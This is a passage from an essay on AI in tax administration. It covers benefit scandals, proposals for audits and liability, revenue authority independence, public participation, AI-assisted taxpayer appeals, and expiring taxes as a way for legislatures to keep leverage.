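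Having human officials make the final decisions did little to help the parents. The courts didn't help much either, because the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing repayments until October 2019. Parliament had passed the strict law and pressed ministers to be tough on fraud. Two of its members, one from a governing party, eventually exposed the scandal with help from journalists and a lawyer for some of the families. After a parliamentary inquiry, the cabinet resigned in January 2021. The prime minister's party came first in the election two months later, and he stayed in office.

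Both scandals involved fairly simple software. Because both concerned benefits, they are a better guide to a future in which people live on government stipends than to ordinary taxation. A claimant who loses her only income can't wait years for a court ruling, and she has no tax payment to withhold.

### Reasons, responsibility and outside audit

Proposals for controlling AI in tax offices address most of the failures in these cases. The tax lawyer Sofía Larrea recommends in *An AI-Powered Automated Tax Code Must Uphold Core Principles* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) that taxpayers get a plain-language explanation of each automated decision and a clear way to contest it in a tribunal or court. An independent authority would review important algorithms before use, and outside auditors would check them regularly. Tax offices would log the data and rules behind each decision. Whoever designs,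 deploys or operates the system would be strictly liable for harm, so victims would not have to prove carelessness.

Robodebt also suggests that a ruling against a method should apply to everyone the method affected, and that auditors need access to documents the agency would rather withhold. Logs would help, but an agency could still log summaries while the software discarded the evidence that mattered. The IRS's case-building pilot carries this danger.

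Deciding who should be responsible is harder. Automation can replace the arbitrary power of many officials with the greater arbitrary power of whoever controls the AI's instructions. Mökander and Schroeder describe the philosophers Sparks and Jayaram's argument that automation makes people freer because they no longer depend on the whims of the official handling their case. A parent facing a hostile Dutch official might agree. But Next Big Idea Club's *Democracy 2.0* points out that a new leader struggles to impose his will on a large civil service and could much more easily change the instructions of an AI model that does its work. A rule requiring a named person to sign any change to those instructions, and requiring the change to be public, would at least show who used that power.

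Nezhad Nisi and colleagues conclude that the EU's data protection law, its AI Act and the European Convention on Human Rights do not adequately address the risks of AI in tax offices. The AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, but its preamble excludes systems used for tax authorities' administrative work from the high-risk law-enforcement category. Guidelines like theirs could fill some of the gaps, though a tax office can drop a guideline more easily than a law.

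Safeguards are also easier to win before an agency relies on the software. Tax Adviser's *AI in tax administration* argues that Britain should put them in place before HMRC automates decisions. A committee that oversees HMRC's professional standards replied that HMRC was far from using AI to do this and already followed many of the suggested practices, such as testing models extensively. The magazine reasonably asks HMRC to publish more about this.

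Parliament could also have its own tax watchdog. Tax Research UK's *The UK needs an Office for Tax Responsibility* (2023) proposes a body that would report to the House of Commons committee that scrutinises public spending. It would mainly examine how much tax HMRC fails to collect and why. That would help honest taxpayers, but a watchdog that looks only for missing revenue might approve of the methods that harmed people in Australia.

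### Can a revenue authority be independent of the ruler?

A president who controls the tax office can use accurate software selectively, so some countries try to make the office independent of him. Since the 1980s, many African governments have moved tax collection from the finance ministry to a separate authority with its own board and pay scales. They mostly wanted more revenue and less corruption, but research has found no clear lasting gain in revenue. Governments still appoint the people in charge of these authorities, so the reforms are weak evidence that a separate agency can resist a determined ruler.

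Since 1998, it has been a crime in the United States for the president or White House staff to ask the IRS to start or stop an audit of a particular taxpayer. An IRS employee who receives such a request must report it to the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration.

This law addresses the danger that cheap enforcement creates, but it has two weaknesses. The president can dismiss the inspector general, and AI makes it less necessary to name particular taxpayers. An official could instead ask for a model that selects small newspapers or charities with foreign donors more often. A modern version of the law would need to cover the rules for choosing audits as well as the choice of individuals, and let an outside auditor test whether those rules mainly affect the president's critics.

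Resignations are a poor substitute for such a law. The Tax Policy Center reports that several experienced IRS leaders, including the acting commissioner, left around the time of the agreement with ICE, but the IRS still released the addresses that summer.

### Making the exchange visible

The experiments in Uganda found that taxpayers demand less in return when they don't notice what they pay. Since 2014 the British government has sent millions of taxpayers a yearly statement showing how much income tax and National Insurance they paid and how the government spends the money. Someone who paid £5,000 can see roughly how much of it went to health or to interest on the national debt.

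Lucy Barnes and colleagues evaluated these statements in a randomised study published in 2018. People who received one learned a little more about public spending, but their attitudes towards redistribution did not change. This doesn't directly test whether they demanded more from the government, but it gives little reason to expect a big effect. The government also chooses the spending categories. The first statements grouped unemployment benefits, disability benefits and some public pensions under "welfare", which made welfare look like the largest item. An independent statistics office could design a fairer statement.

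Participatory budgeting lets residents choose some local investments themselves. Porto Alegre in Brazil introduced it in 1989, and many other Brazilian cities followed. Sónia Gonçalves found that cities that adopted it spent a larger share of their budgets on sanitation and health, and that fewer infants died there. These cities chose to adopt it, so better or more left-wing local governments might explain part of the difference. A mayor who can introduce participatory budgeting can usually also end it. Porto Alegre's programme lost influence after the party that created it lost power, and the city suspended it in 2017.

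Stephen Daly, a tax law scholar at King's College London and a co-author of the guidelines by Nezhad Nisi and colleagues, thinks AI could strengthen the exchange. In *Artificial Intelligence, the Rule of Law and Public Administration*, he argues that AI can undermine the rule of law but can also help tax authorities live up to it. His 2025 report, *Taxing Better*, makes five recommendations for using AI in the British tax system to improve democratic participation and make taxation more legitimate, according to TaxProf Blog's *Daly: Using AI to Advance Democracy*. In *How AI can help democratise tax administration*, he adds that AI could greatly expand public engagement with tax policy.

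This is plausible because ordinary people rarely take part in tax consultations, which are long and technical. Software could explain how a proposal would affect a nurse with two children, or sort a hundred thousand replies so that officials could read the main arguments. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial Intelligence Citizen Participation* (2026) finds that AI can make participation easier to join and to run on a large scale, but that it strengthens participation only if the government gets better at listening.

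Mökander and Schroeder suggest that using AI to design tax rates could also open tax policy to public debate. A government has to tell the software exactly what to aim for, such as how much growth to give up for a given fall in inequality, and people can argue about that goal if the government publishes it. Mökander and Schroeder also warn that a single goal crowds out other political values and people's sense of what they owe each other.

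Daly's proposal would mainly replace taxpayers' feeling of being owed something, and perhaps some of the information that early councils gave to rulers. But a modern government that already has everyone's records needs that information less, so it can hold the consultation and ignore the results. Participation of this kind will therefore probably do the most good where politicians also need votes, or where the legislature can't renew a tax until it has published the results and responded to them.

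### Taxpayers with their own AI

Taxpayers can use AI as well. A self-employed plumber could ask a program to check his assessment against the law, find a deduction he missed and write his appeal. This only works if he can see the data the tax office used. European data protection law gives people a right to a copy of their own data, but lets governments restrict that right to protect tax collection. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials gave some parents copies of their files with most of the text blacked out.

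If appeals become cheap for everyone, they could raise the cost of enforcement again. In Brazil, lawyers already use AI to bring cases at an unprecedented rate, and new cases have grown by nearly 40% in five years, according to Schneier on Security, though not all of that growth comes from AI. In the illustration with cheap monitoring, if many good appeals raised enforcement cost from 2 to 6, the ruler's net income from force would fall from 25 to 21, and the most he would concede for willing payment would rise from 4 to 8.

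If taxpayers use AI assistants to appeal their tax bills, a ruler can respond by making them pay the disputed tax first, charging a fee, or answering the appeals with his own AI. Bad appeals would also delay good ones. Even a perfect assistant would have only one taxpayer's records, while the state can compare those of millions. Appeals may correct people's tax bills without giving them a say over the tax rate.

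AI helps taxpayers more when it helps them act together. The National Endowment for Democracy's *Leveraging AI for Democracy* (2024) describes an AI tool that opponents of Kenya's 2024 finance bill built during the protests to explain the bill and its effects. The president gave way because of the crowds rather than the tool, but people are more likely to join a protest if they understand what a tax will cost them.

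### Should tax collection stay difficult?

If governments kept tax enforcement slow and expensive to preserve citizens' leverage, wage earners, who can hide very little, would face higher taxes or worse schools and courts because of other people's evasion.

In the bank-matching example, the executive loses 13 if the power lapses, of which 9 is tax that evaders now keep and 4 is extra spending on enforcement. Honest taxpayers gain nothing directly and may have to make up the shortfall. A legislature that cares about them will hesitate to use its veto, and the executive will know that.

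But a legislature can require consent without making collection inefficient, by making part of the tax expire instead of the power to find income. Suppose bank matching continues, but 5 of the 30 that the ruler demands expire each year unless the legislature renews them. With a tenth of income still hidden, the ruler loses 4.5 if the legislature refuses, and everyone's tax bill falls by the same proportion, whether or not they can hide income. The legislature can make the expiring share larger or smaller to apply more or less pressure. A threat to withhold a small share is more believable than a threat to withhold the whole tax, because losing the small share wouldn't force hospitals to close.

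Monitoring powers may still need expiry dates, since officials can abuse records even when the tax is fair. But the legislature could then refuse to renew the powers because of such abuse, without also having to rely on renewal as its main way of bargaining over money.

All of this depends on a legislature that can refuse the ruler's demands. People in an autocracy don't have one, and their ruler is unlikely to create one just as he stops needing their cooperation. For them, clumsy tax collection may be worth keeping for now, even though it also protects evaders and leaves schools short of money.
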